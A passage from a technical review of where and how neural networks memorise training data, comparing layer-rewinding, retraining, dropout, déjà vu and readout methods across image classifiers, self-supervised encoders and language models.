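| Low | High | Birds against a blue sky, which resemble aeroplanes | Near 1 |
| High | Low | Ostriches | High |
| High | High | Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird | Mixed |

Mislabelled images belong with the birds that resemble aeroplanes, because networks confidently put them in another class unless trained on their labels. Neither depth alone is enough to predict the leave-out score. The left-out depth is low for both garden birds and mislabelled images, but their leave-out scores are at opposite extremes. The included depth is low for the ostriches, although networks usually misclassify such images when they have not trained on them. For the 100 images that best fit this description, a ResNet18 had a left-out accuracy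 of only 25%, which implies a leave-out score of about 0.75 if the networks fitted them in training.

For the same 100 left-out images, a K-NN readout at layer 4 was 98% accurate, so the later layers evidently turned correct classifications into wrong ones. But Baldock and colleagues selected these images partly for their low included depth, meaning that early readouts already gave the correct label when the network had trained on them. Selecting such images requires knowing their labels, so reading out at layer 4 is not a general way to improve a classifier.

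Lukasik and colleagues compared prediction depth directly with leave-out scores, using networks of several sizes trained on CIFAR-100. The correlation was above 0.7 at every size they compared, far higher than the 0.08 that Becker and colleagues found for random-label accuracy. A correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation unexplained. Leave-out scores gather near 0 and 1, increasingly so in larger networks, whereas prediction depths have a single peak. A threshold on depth would therefore fall among many images with similar depths and could not cleanly separate memorised images from the rest. Another substitute that needs little compute, the average probability that a network gives an image's label during training, has the same drawback.

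A difficult image may have a low leave-out score for two reasons. A small network may fail to learn its label, or a large one may be able to classify it from the other images. Suppose that 20% of small networks classify an unusual photograph of a sunflower correctly, whether or not they trained on it. Its score is 0. Medium-sized networks always classify it correctly when they train on it but only 30% of the time when it is left out, so its score is 0.7. Large networks classify it correctly 90% of the time without having trained on it, and the score falls to 0.1.

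An image's memorisation score often changes with network size. Lukasik and colleagues found that the score rose and then fell with size for 18.7% of CIFAR-100 training images, fell for 10.5%, rose for 29.8% and stayed constant for 39.5%. These figures ignore changes below 0.1. Images whose scores kept rising were often mislabelled or showed more than one object, while the other images with changing scores tended to be hard but correctly labelled. Prediction depth, as a fraction of network depth, usually stayed about the same across sizes, so it did not reflect most of these changes.

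### Rewinding one layer

Readouts usually show codes grouping by wrong labels only in layers near the output, as Cohen and colleagues observed. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, reached a similar conclusion from the codes and then tested it by changing weights. They redrew some of the CIFAR-100 labels at random (half of them for the main accuracy curves) and trained VGG-16 and other networks on the result. Each network trained until it fitted nearly all the labels or had made 1,000 passes through the data.

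Their measure of the codes, manifold capacity, extends Cover's theorem from single codes to whole classes. Each class gets one of two labels at random, shared by all its images, and the capacity is the largest number of classes per dimension for which a flat boundary can usually separate the two labels. They used 50 images per class. If the images of a class have nothing in common, each is effectively a separate random point, and Cover's limit of two points per dimension allows only 2/50 = 0.04 classes per dimension.

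When test accuracy peaked during training, grouping the relabelled images by their true class gave a capacity that rose with depth, while grouping them by given label gave values close to 0.04. By the end of training, the capacity for given labels had risen sharply in the last few layers, and the capacity for true labels had fallen there. The earlier layers had hardly changed.

If memorisation happens in the last layers, undoing their late training should restore test accuracy. Stephenson and colleagues took the VGG-16 from the end of training and replaced the weights of a single layer with those from an earlier pass through the training data. Rewinding the last convolutional layer, without changing the three layers after it, raised test accuracy to more than 90% of the best value reached during training.

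This is good evidence that one late layer can control how well the network classifies new images. It is weaker evidence that the wrong labels are stored in that layer, because test accuracy does not measure whether the network still gives those labels to the training images. In the ten-class example, the lookup table that gives new images their true class has perfect test accuracy and still returns every wrong training label.

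The early layers' codes settle early in training, but their weights took longer to settle than those of later layers, judged by how much rewinding the weights affected accuracy. Readouts would also not predict this. It is probably because later layers adapt to the exact codes they receive, so small changes in an early layer might disrupt the network while barely affecting how the codes group by class.

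A lack of training signal does not explain why early layers resist wrong labels, since the gradients there did not vanish. Stephenson and colleagues instead explain why networks ignore random labels at first. For the output weight that connects unit u to class c, the gradient is

average over images of (p_c − y_c) h_u

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c, y_c is 1 for images with that given label and 0 for others, and h_u is the unit's activation. At the start, p_c is about 1/C for every image. Random labels have no relation to h_u, so the two terms cancel except for chance differences, which shrink as one over the square root of the number of images. Images with correct labels share features, so their contributions add up. Later in training, the two groups contribute about equally.

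### Retraining a layer on correct labels

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) challenged the view that memorisation happens in the last layers. They gave 10% of the images a wrong label and trained ResNet-9, ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They recorded how often the network still returned the wrong labels, rather than its test accuracy.

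Rewinding one of the final layers to its weights from before the thirtieth of 50 training passes hardly reduced the number of wrong labels the networks returned, even though they had learned fewer than 20% of those labels by then. Some other layers did matter, but which ones depended on the architecture, and the same layers mattered for correctly labelled images.

A rewound layer may simply no longer fit its neighbours, so Maini and colleagues added a stricter test. They reset one layer to its initial random weights, froze the others, and retrained the reset layer for up to 20 passes on correctly labelled images only. For most layers of ResNet-9, including the last few, the network again gave nearly 100% of the mislabelled images their wrong labels, even though the reset layer had been retrained without those images.

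At the output layer, this result follows from the way codes cluster. If the code of a deer labelled "frog" already lies among the codes of real frogs, an output layer trained to recognise real frogs will also classify this deer as a frog. An early layer can also be replaced if correctly labelled images are enough to teach the new layer the features that later layers use. In both cases, the rest of the network holds the information needed to produce the wrong label.

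The test can show that a layer is unnecessary but not that it is necessary. If the wrong labels disappear, retraining may have found different weights that fit the correctly labelled images equally well. This happened with layer 5 on MNIST, where the network returned over 70% of the wrong labels partway through retraining but under 10% at the end.

Maini and colleagues also compared the gradients from correctly and wrongly labelled images. In every layer, the wrongly labelled 10% contributed about as much to the gradient as the other 90%, so no layer stood out as the place where the network learned them. The two gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine below −0.75 for most of the time the network was memorising. They take this as a sign that learning the wrong labels works against learning the correct ones. However, some opposition is inevitable, because when the total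 gradient is small, the contributions of any two parts that make up the dataset must nearly cancel.

The results were similar when no labels were wrong. Maini and colleagues selected atypical images that networks classify correctly less than half the time when the images are left out of training. They retrained each layer in turn on the remaining images, and the network still classified all the atypical ones correctly. This test is closer to the leave-out definition of memorisation, which does not require wrong labels.

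### A few units in many layers

If no single layer is responsible, a small group of units spread across layers might be. To look for such a group, Maini and colleagues removed units from a ResNet-9 one at a time, counting a whole filter as one unit. At each step they chose the unit whose removal seemed likely to do the most harm to one image's prediction and the least to a random batch of others. They stopped when the image's predicted class changed.

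Wrongly labelled images needed an average of 5.1 removals, compared with 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. Fewer than ten removals were enough for over 90% of the wrongly labelled images, and these removals reduced the network's accuracy on other images less than those for correctly labelled images did. The critical units were spread across many layers, with a similar distribution for both groups.

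Maini and colleagues conclude that memorisation is confined to a few scattered units. But if removing a few units changes a prediction, the prediction may instead have been fragile. A deer labelled "frog" still looks like a deer, so the network may favour "frog" only narrowly, in which case almost any well-chosen removal would reverse the prediction. This is likely, since mislabelled images tend to have high prediction depths in training, and high depths go with small margins. Comparing correctly and wrongly labelled images with equal margins would help to distinguish the two explanations.

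They also showed that training can force memorisation into chosen units. Ordinary dropout switches off random units at each training step. In their version, example-tied dropout, some units in each layer are always on. Each image also has its own small selection of the remaining units, which are on only when the network trains on that image. After training, they switched off all the image-specific units.

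| Dataset | Correctly labelled training images | Wrong labels returned | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% → 90.8% | 99.3% → 3.1% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.9% → 95.8% | 99.6% → 1.4% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

The network lost almost all the wrong labels but became slightly more accurate on new images. Most of the other training images it lost were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the original dataset. With ordinary dropout, the network still memorised 99.5% of the wrong CIFAR-10 labels. These results show that a network can keep memorised labels in separate units if the training method provides such units, but not that ordinary training separates the labels in this way.

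### Four methods on text classifiers

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports evidence that memorisation occurs in deep layers and evidence that it is spread across many layers. The studies behind these two views often use different methods, networks and data. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov applied four methods to the same networks. They trained four 12-layer language models, including BERT and OPT, on 12 text classification tasks after changing 15% of the labels.

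The first two of the four methods change weights. The first resets layers to their weights from before training on the task and retrains them on correctly labelled examples, much as Maini and colleagues did. The second swaps layers with those of a network trained on the original labels. The third measures how much each layer's weights would have to change for the network to forget the wrong labels. The fourth is a readout with one hidden layer that predicts from an example's code whether its label was changed. If the readout's score rises from one layer to the next, this suggests that the later layer takes part in memorisation.

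Dankers and Titov first tested the methods on networks in which they knew which layers had memorised the wrong labels. They let the task with wrong labels change only two of the 12 layers, while a second task trained all of them. Swapping and retraining identified the two layers almost perfectly, but the test favours these methods because it confines memorisation to whole layers and they replace whole layers. The layer that the readout ranked highest was one of the two only slightly more than 60% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The gradient method did about as well as the readout.

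When all the layers could learn the wrong labels, no single layer was essential. Changing even the layer with the greatest effect usually removed less than 15% of the memorisation that changing all 12 would remove. In two tasks that Dankers and Titov examined in detail, removing the memorisation completely required changing 7 to 10 layers. The average error on correctly labelled examples was only 0.3% after swapping layers, so the damage was specific to the memorised labels.

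Early layers generally mattered more than late ones, whereas the readout placed more weight on deeper layers. The random-label heads of Becker and colleagues gave another profile that peaked at layer 7, on a different 12-layer language model.

To see what happens between the first layer and the last, Dankers and Titov tracked each mislabelled example along the line that joins the mean codes of its true and given classes. One can write its position at a layer as

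t = (h − μ_true)·(μ_given − μ_true) / ‖μ_given − μ_true‖²

where h is the example's code and μ_true and μ_given are the two class means. The position is 0 at the mean of the true class and 1 at the mean of the given class. Mislabelled examples moved gradually from one to the other, beginning in the first layers.

The layer where mislabelled examples passed the halfway point depended on the task. In RTE, where the network decides whether one sentence follows from another, they passed it early. Replacing the bottom six layers of OPT stopped it from returning the wrong labels, but replacing the top six was less effective. In TREC, which sorts questions by topic, they passed it later, and replacing either half of the layers worked. Across tasks, the better a network classified new examples, the later its mislabelled examples passed the halfway point, with a rank correlation of 0.75. Memorisation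 in late layers therefore seems typical of tasks that the network has learned well, which may be why it appears so often in image classifiers.

### Decodable labels and necessary weights

A readout shows where a label becomes decodable, or easy to recover from the code, while a change to the weights shows which layers the network needs to produce the label. These can be different layers even in a very simple case. For example, a deer labelled "frog" might have the following positions in a six-layer network, again with 0 for "deer" and 1 for "frog".

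| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Shift added by the layer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

A readout that picks the nearer class mean switches from "deer" to "frog" at layer 4. But removing that layer's shift leaves a final position of 0.80, which is still closer to "frog". Removing any other single layer's shift also leaves the final position closer to "frog", since the largest shift is only 0.25. Intervening on one layer at a time would therefore not locate the memorisation at any layer, even though the readout would place it at layer 4.

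The first three layers can still be crucial. If the later layers respond to a small shift from the earlier ones, removing that shift also prevents the larger shifts that follow. No class readout at layer 3 would show this, because the image's representation there still resembles a deer's. Something similar happened in the augmented networks of Anagnostidis and colleagues, where the projector produced random labels that K-NN could not recover from the encoder's output.

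A label can also be decodable at a layer whose own weights are replaceable. K-NN may recover every wrong label from the last hidden layer of a network that has fitted them. But if earlier layers have already arranged the codes so that K-NN can do this, the last hidden layer can be retrained without the wrong labels.

The results of Stephenson and colleagues fit this picture if one layer supplies most of the shift. If the positions were 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1, undoing the fifth layer would leave the image at 0.3, and the network would classify it as a deer again. Several differences between the studies could explain why one layer would supply most of the shift. VGG-16 has no connections that bypass a layer, unlike the ResNets and transformers in the other experiments, and half of its labels were random instead of 10% or 15%. To find out which difference matters, researchers would need to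 rewind the same layers in networks with and without such connections, at the same share of wrong labels, and record test accuracy and the wrong labels the networks return.

The distinction matters in practice when removing memorised information. Dankers and Titov warn that a local change may flip the network's answer while leaving traces of the old one in other layers. They also cite work on stored facts which found that a localisation method was not the best guide to which layers to edit.

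### Removing directions instead of layers

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) separates the weights according to curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Suppose moving in one direction changes the loss on only one of 50,000 images, with a curvature of 1,000 for that image, while moving in another changes the loss on every image, with a curvature of 1 for each. Averaged over all the images, the curvature is 0.02 in the first direction and 1 in the second. Directions with low average curvature are therefore a natural place to look for weights used for only a few examples.

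The method keeps the directions that account for a chosen share of the total curvature and removes the rest, without using information about which examples the network has memorised. This strongly reduced memorisation in both language models and vision transformers. The vision transformers also became more accurate on validation images, much as the networks with example-tied dropout became more accurate on test images after their image-specific units were removed.

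The removed directions were used for more than memorisation. The edited language models became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but mostly kept their ability to answer questions from a supplied text and to reason logically without numbers. Arithmetic seems to depend on weights that matter for relatively few examples, even though a network can learn general rules for it.

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) applies a similar idea to the units of a network trained on arithmetic with some wrong answers. It ranks the units by an importance score, assigns the high-scoring ones to generalisation and the low-scoring ones to memorisation, and treats each group as a smaller network:

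f_G(a, b) = Σ w_m φ(u_m·e_a + v_m·e_b) + μ

The sum runs over the units m in the group, e_a and e_b encode the two numbers, u_m and v_m are unit m's incoming weights, φ is its activation function, w_m holds its outgoing weights, and μ is a constant. This test is more demanding than removing units until one answer changes. A division would be clean only if one group solved new problems without returning the wrong training answers and the other returned those answers by itself. Fragile predictions could not produce that result, because each group must work without the other.

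## Image encoders and language models trained without class labels

The evidence so far comes mostly from networks trained to predict class labels, where a researcher could plant wrong labels and check whether a readout recovered them. Many image encoders, and language models in their main phase of training, learn without class labels. They can still retain information specific to one example, such as which bird stood in front of a particular patch of water. To measure this, the researcher withholds part of a training example and tests whether a readout can recover it from the network's code for the rest.

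### The déjà vu test

A common way to train an image encoder without labels is to make two randomly cropped and recoloured versions of each photograph and reward the encoder for giving them similar codes. One crop may show only water and the other only a black swan. The encoder can make their codes similar by learning that water often appears with waterbirds, or by memorising that this particular patch of water appeared with a black swan.

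Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, designed a test that separates these two possibilities ("SSL" stands for self-supervised learning, the usual name for training without labels). It has four steps:

1. Take three separate sets of ImageNet photographs: A, B and a public set of 500,000. Train one encoder on A and another on B, in the same way.
2. Choose a photograph from A and cut out the largest background crop that does not overlap the box drawn around any object.
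3. Encode the crop with the encoder trained on A, find the 100 nearest codes in the public set, and take their most common label as the guess.
4. Repeat the third step with the encoder trained on B, which never saw the photograph.

Meehan and colleagues then swapped the roles of A and B and averaged the results. The readout stores only public photographs, so it can't have memorised the label of the photograph under test, and no image can be among its own nearest neighbours. The results changed little for values of K above 50.

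The two encoders gave different results for a photograph of a dam whose background crop contained only water. The nearest public photographs all showed dams with the encoder trained on A, but showed other things found in water, such as sea turtles and submarines, with the encoder trained on B. For another dam photograph, the crop included part of a concrete structure, and the nearest photographs showed dams with both encoders.

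### From two guesses to a share of photographs

Each photograph has four possible outcomes. The shares below are for VICReg, one of the training methods tested, after 1,000 passes through the data.

| Encoder that saw the photograph | Encoder that did not | Interpretation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Memorisation or chance | Over 15% |
| Wrong | Right | Chance | Under 5% |
| Right | Right | Correlation | Cancels out |
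| Wrong | Wrong | No association found | Cancels out |

Chance should produce the outcomes in the top two rows equally often, because the encoders differ only in their training photographs and random settings. Meehan and colleagues therefore subtract 5% from 15% and conclude that VICReg memorised at least 10% of its training set in this sense. The subtraction gives the same result as comparing overall accuracy, since

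(right only with A + right with both) − (right only with B + right with both) = right only with A − right only with B

The figure is an average effect, like the gaps between training and test accuracy discussed earlier, so it could come from a large effect on a few photographs or a small effect on many. The effect on one photograph cannot exceed 100 points, so at least 10% of the photographs must have been affected. Applying the figure to the whole training set assumes that the photographs tested are typical. All of them had marked objects and a background crop of at least 100 by 100 pixels.

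Meehan and colleagues also report a déjà vu score, the accuracy gap on the most confident fifth of guesses. A guess is confident when the neighbours mostly agree. Each encoder has its own most confident fifth, so the two accuracies can come from different photographs. A score of 30 points therefore does not mean that the encoder memorised 30% of them. Scores for the training methods they compared ranged from 8.0 to 33.2, with VICReg and Barlow Twins highest.

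A network trained with class labels scored lower than every label-free method except BYOL. This is surprising because supervised training repeatedly pairs random crops of a photograph, some showing mostly background, with the label of the whole photograph.

The usual comparison of training and test accuracy did not reveal the effect. Between 250 and 1,000 training passes, VICReg's déjà vu score rose from under 10 to over 30, while the gap between a linear readout's training and test accuracy changed by only a few points. Enlarging the training set from 100,000 to 500,000 photographs hardly changed the déjà vu score but more than halved the linear readout's gap. The two measures probably differ because the linear readout receives photographs with the object in view, so it can recognise the object without remembering the photograph. A larger training set also reduces the readout's own overfitting.

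The choice of layer also matters. VICReg adds a three-layer projector to its encoder for training, and the results above come from the projector's output. Guesses made from the encoder's own code, which people normally use after training, were almost equally accurate for the two encoders. Most of the difference appeared in the last two layers of the projector. With SimCLR, whose projector has only two layers, the difference was about as large in the encoder's code as at the projector's output.

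As in the networks of Anagnostidis and colleagues, the projector's only input is the encoder's code, so the code for one patch of water must differ from the codes for similar patches even where K-NN does not detect the hidden object.

The neighbours sometimes revealed more than the class. ImageNet has a single class for badgers, yet background crops from photos of two European badgers retrieved European badgers, and those from photos of two American badgers retrieved American ones. Meehan and colleagues picked these examples by hand from the 40 most confident guesses in the class, so the examples show that an encoder can retain such details but not how often it does.

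### Replacing the second encoder with a classifier

The test needs two encoders trained on different photographs, so it can't be run on most published encoders. In *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025) replaced the second encoder with a classifier that predicts the hidden object directly from the background crop. They trained the classifier on 300,000 photographs and ran the memorisation test on a different 300,000, so the classifier could not have memorised the answers.

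They tried two classifiers. One was a ResNet-50 trained on the crops. The other first listed the things visible in the crop, such as "pole" and "water", and then applied a naive Bayes rule:

P(object | things seen) = P(object) × Π P(thing | object)/P(thing)

Suppose one photograph in a thousand shows a gondola. If poles appear in 30% of gondola backgrounds and 2% of all backgrounds, seeing a pole multiplies the score for "gondola" by 15. If water appears in 60% of gondola backgrounds and 10% of all backgrounds, seeing water multiplies the score by another 6. Together they raise the score from 0.001 to 0.09. The rule selects the object with the highest score.

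For VICReg and Barlow Twins, using the ResNet-50 classifier as the reference gave about the same total amount of memorisation as using a second encoder. But any two references, whether encoders or classifiers, gave the same result on only about 40% of photographs when used to test whether the object could be predicted from the background. On photographs where three different reference encoders all predicted the object correctly, the ResNet-50 classifier was correct 58% of the time. The method is therefore better suited to comparing encoders than to deciding whether an encoder has memorised a particular photograph.

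Even the totals are less reliable than in the original test, which compared two encoders trained in the same way on similar photographs. Those encoders should be equally accurate if neither memorises anything, but an encoder and a separately designed classifier may differ even without memorisation. If the classifier misses a real correlation that the encoder has learned, the test counts the encoder's correct guess as memorisation. Kokhlikyan and colleagues acknowledge that this can inflate the result. Running the same comparison on photographs that the encoder never saw would measure the error, because any gap there cannot come from memorisation.

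In *Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024) adapted the déjà vu memorisation test to models trained on images with captions. They use the caption of a training image to retrieve similar public images, and check how many of the objects in the training image also appear in the retrieved ones. The memorisation score is the share of training images for which the model under test retrieves objects more precisely than a reference model, minus the share for which the reference model does better.

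Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared two references for measuring memorisation in a CLIP model they trained on 40 million image-caption pairs. One was a second CLIP model trained on other pairs, and the other was a ready-made text model. When they retrieved ten images and predicted only the ten most likely objects, the memorisation scores were 0.06 with the second CLIP model and 0.07 with the text model. When they retrieved 100 images and predicted every object, the scores were 0.054 and at least 0.19, respectively. Using the text model can thus more than triple the apparent memorisation.

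Kokhlikyan and colleagues also tested published encoders trained on all of ImageNet and found less memorisation than in encoders of the same type trained on 300,000 photographs. They suggest that more data improves generalisation. Meehan and colleagues had found that dataset size had almost no effect between 100,000 and 500,000 photographs, so other differences in training may also have contributed.

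A model might retain more than the hidden object. *Captured by Captions* (2025) argues that the caption version of the test ignores spatial relationships and visual patterns.

### Measuring memorisation layer by layer

Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, measured memorisation in each layer without using any labels, even for the readout. Their method compares an encoder trained on a photograph with one trained without it. For each encoder, they take randomly altered versions of the photograph and measure the average distance between the codes. The score is

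(d_without − d_with) / (d_without + d_with)

where d_with is the distance in the encoder that trained on the photograph and d_without is the distance in the other one. If the distances are 1 and 2, the score is (2 − 1)/(2 + 1) = 0.33. Zero means that training on the photograph made no difference.

The table gives average scores for a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR.

| Layer | Random training images | 50 most memorised | 50 least memorised |
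|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.144 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.225 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.183 | 0.402 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0.246 | 0.599 | 0.061 |
| 8 | 0.308 | 0.817 | 0.073 |

A score of 0.308 means that distances are 1.9 times as large in the encoder that never saw the image as in the one that did, and 0.817 means they are ten times as large. The average rose by about 0.03 at every layer, so no single layer accounts for the final value. This agrees with Dankers and Titov's results on text classifiers, where mislabelled examples moved gradually from their true class to their given one.

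Which images count as most memorised depends on the layer. Layers 7 and 8 shared 94 of their 100 highest-scoring images, but layers 1 and 8 shared only 16. In a small vision transformer, the scores again rose with depth. They rose more across the fully connected layers than across the attention layers, which combine information from different patches of the image. In the last block, the increases were 0.022 and 0.010 respectively.

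Like other measures based on distance, the score is sensitive to the scale of the codes. If one encoder produced codes with twice the magnitude of the other's, all its distances would double, and every image would score 0.33 even if neither encoder had memorised anything. Scoring images that neither encoder trained on would expose this problem, because their average score should be zero.

Wang and colleagues checked their results by replacing layers of the encoder with layers from an encoder trained on another dataset, STL10. Replacing the layers with the largest increases in score lowered the accuracy of linear readouts on CIFAR-10 the most. This shows that those layers matter for classifying images, but not that they store particular images, because accuracy on new images would also fall if the layers had learned general features. Choosing a layer by its increase in score had little practical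 benefit in the simplest case, where only one layer was adapted to STL10. Adapting the layer with the largest increase gave 53.0% accuracy and adapting the last layer gave 52.7%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

They also scored individual units by comparing a unit's strongest average response to any training image with its mean response to the others. High-scoring units occurred throughout the encoder, including the first layer. But this score uses no second encoder, so a unit that detects stripes would score highly if the training set contained a single zebra, even if it responded just as strongly to zebras outside the training set.

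The distance measure can also disagree with the déjà vu test, and neither measures everything an encoder has retained. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) compared the two on masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden patches of an image. These encoders scored much higher than those trained with other label-free methods on the déjà vu test, but lower on the distance measure. The paper suggests that filling in patches creates strong links between background and object, which can raise the déjà vu score. The distance measure may give lower scores because masked autoencoders are not trained to give two versions of an image similar codes.

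### Correct answers behind memorised wrong ones

Language models learn to predict the next piece of text, so a researcher can plant a wrong answer in the text itself. Du and colleagues did this in the experiments described earlier. Their small transformers memorised the wrong answers, but the middle layers still held the correct ones. The strength of this evidence depends on how the team fitted and scored the readouts.

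In Du and colleagues' relational task, the model learned facts such as "Adam's mentor is Drew" and "Drew has a crush on Helen" from 4,000 sentences. It also trained on 6,400 questions that combine two facts, with 1,600 more held back. In the main experiment, 5% of the training questions, or 320, had wrong answers. Du and colleagues fitted a linear readout to 80% of the codes in each group and scored it on the other 20%. To read out the correct answers to the mislabelled questions, they therefore fitted it on 256 codes and scored it on 64. The accuracy of just over 30% at layer 5 was about 20 correct answers, while guessing among 20 people would give about three.

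This is well above chance, but the readout may have learned some of the answers itself, because two questions can share their second step. For example, "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" and "Who is the crush of Bea's teacher?" have the same answer if Drew is both Adam's mentor and Bea's teacher. There are 400 such combinations of a middle person and a second relation. If the split was random, about 47% of the scored questions would share their combination with a question used for fitting, and a readout that recognised the combination and stored its answer could score about 50%. It could do this only if the code identified Drew as Adam's mentor, so the model would still have computed the first step. Keeping all questions with the same second step on one side of the split would show whether the model had also computed the final answer.

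An intervention by Du and colleagues supports the view that the model still reasons about these questions. They repeatedly removed from the codes the directions that let a linear readout identify the middle person, until the readout's accuracy fell below 10%. The model then became less likely to give its memorised wrong answers, especially when they edited layer 2. A pure lookup from question to answer would not depend on the identity of the middle person, such as Adam's mentor.

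In the other task, four-digit addition, the researchers compared the network before and after memorisation to show how it stored the wrong sums. It had learned that 3536 + 4028 is 6108 (the correct answer is 7564). For this sum, the activation of the most influential unit fell from 2.07 to 0.18 after memorisation, while the unit's responses to other sums kept their general pattern. When the researchers restored the earlier activations in the higher layers, the network favoured the wrong answers much less, and its answers to new sums hardly changed.

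### Holding out a whole text

Large language models can recite some passages from their training data, such as standard software licences. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) tested whether the codes of such passages share a recognisable sign of memorisation. They paired each memorised text with a paraphrase that the model could not recite. For example, the MIT licence contains "Permission is hereby granted", and its paraphrase begins "Permission is explicitly denied".

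A linear readout fitted to a single pair scored 1.000 on every model. It only has to learn which words belong to which text, so the score doesn't measure memorisation. Adding more versions of the same two texts would not help. Rupa and Andy put 24 different neutral openings before each text, but if a readout were fitted to some of these versions and scored on others, the same words would still appear in both sets.

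They therefore held out whole texts. With seven pairs, they fitted the readout to six and scored it on both texts of the seventh, repeating this until they had left out each pair once. Each fit used 6 × 2 × 24 = 288 codes, and each scoring used 48. The readout can succeed only if some difference between memorised texts and paraphrases carries over to a new pair.

The first of two null tests shuffled the labels used for fitting, as in the controls described earlier. The second replaced the memorised texts with another set of paraphrases, to measure how well a readout could separate two groups of texts that the model had not memorised. The "gap" in the table is the real accuracy minus the accuracy at separating the two sets of paraphrases. The results are for eight pairs of texts and Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers.

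| Layer | Memorised text or paraphrase | Two sets of paraphrases | Shuffled labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 0.563 | 0.500 | 0.500 | +0.063 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.568 | 0.375 | +0.307 |
| 4 | 0.924 | 0.494 | 0.526 | +0.430 |
| 6 | 0.992 | 0.455 | 0.549 | +0.537 |

Averaged over all layers after the word vectors, the gap was +0.347 for Pythia-70M, +0.191 for GPT-2 Medium and +0.297 for Mistral-7B. In the middle layers, the readout separated the two sets of paraphrases with an accuracy of about 0.7 on GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 on Mistral-7B. Without the second null test, these gaps and accuracies would have looked like memorisation.

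A more serious problem is that more than half of the average gap appears without training. With seven pairs, an untrained Pythia-70M, which has memorised nothing, had an average gap of +0.188, compared with +0.323 for the trained model. The likely cause is that the memorised texts are all originals, while the controls are all paraphrases written for the experiment. Comparing two sets of paraphrases cannot detect this difference.

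The gaps in the later layers are better evidence. In the untrained network, the gap was largest at the first layer (+0.327) and fell to −0.042 at the sixth. In the trained network, it reached +0.643 at the fourth layer and was still +0.241 at the sixth. Training changes how the later layers separate these texts, although a trained model might also be better at recognising an awkward paraphrase.

Rupa and Andy repeated the test on a larger set, with 30 texts from the Pile, the public collection Pythia trained on. They chose texts for which the model correctly predicted 98% of the continuation on average, and controls for which it predicted 35%. The readout's best accuracy on held-out texts was 0.965, while shuffled labels gave an average of 0.556. The controls were real documents this time, which removes the problem with paraphrases, but they also came from the Pile, so the model had trained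 on both groups. The readout therefore separates text the model can reproduce from text it cannot, and some text is easy to reproduce because it is repetitive or predictable. Of the 30 texts, 28 came from the code-sharing site GitHub.

The readout also uses a direction that the model hardly needs for reciting the text. When Rupa and Andy removed this direction from the codes at layer 4 of Pythia-70M, the gap there fell from +0.643 to +0.161, but the model still recited the passages. The average log-probability per word or word fragment fell by at most 0.116.

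Rupa and Andy also used the readout to test methods for making a model forget a passage. After their own method, the readout put every held-out text in the wrong class at the last layer, an accuracy of zero. Reversing its predictions would make them all correct, so this result does not show that the model forgot the passage. They therefore report the higher of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy.

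With so few texts, this correction makes chance results look impressive. With shuffled labels, the best score from five layers reached 0.929 in about one case in twenty. The original model scored 0.929 at its last layer, as did three of the four existing forgetting methods in the comparison. These scores are weak evidence that the methods left a trace of the passages.

### When training text and other text differ

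A membership readout, which is meant to distinguish training examples from unseen ones, has the same difficulty with matching. Suppose a model trained on news up to the end of 2023, and a researcher collects 1,000 articles from 2023 as training text and 1,000 from 2025 as unseen text. If 40% of the later articles mention a year or an event that none of the earlier ones could, a rule based only on those mentions classifies 70% of the articles correctly. A readout of the model's codes could reach 70% in the same way, whether or not the model had trained on any of the articles. Differences in topic, source or formatting have the same effect.

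Holding out articles at random does not solve the problem, because the later held-out articles also mention 2025. Shuffling the labels does not solve it either, because that removes their link to the date along with any link to memorisation.

A control in Rupa and Andy's experiment on GPT-2 Medium shows that a readout can detect style instead of memorisation. They tested their readouts, which had been fitted to texts that included several licences, on 19 legal passages that the model had not memorised. The readout of the word vectors, which the model looks up before its layers do any computation, classified 93.9% of the passages as memorised, evidently because it had learned to recognise legal language. The readout at layer 21 classified only 14.9% as memorised, so it relied on something other than legal style.

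The background classifiers of Kokhlikyan and colleagues never use the encoder under test, so their correct guesses measure what the data alone reveal about the hidden object. For text, the equivalent is a classifier that tries to separate training text from unseen text using only the words of each document. If it is as accurate as the readout, the readout's accuracy is no evidence of memorisation.

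A readout may beat this baseline only because the trained model's codes reveal an article's date more clearly than a list of its words does. A stricter comparison fits a readout to the codes of a similar model that trained on neither set of articles. If that readout separates the two sets equally well, the separation comes from differences between the articles rather than memorisation.

The safest solution is to divide the documents at random before training, as Meehan and colleagues did with their photographs. Date, topic and style then differ between the two sets only by chance, as long as near-copies stay on the same side of the split. For an existing model, the best substitute is text its developers withheld at random from the same collection.
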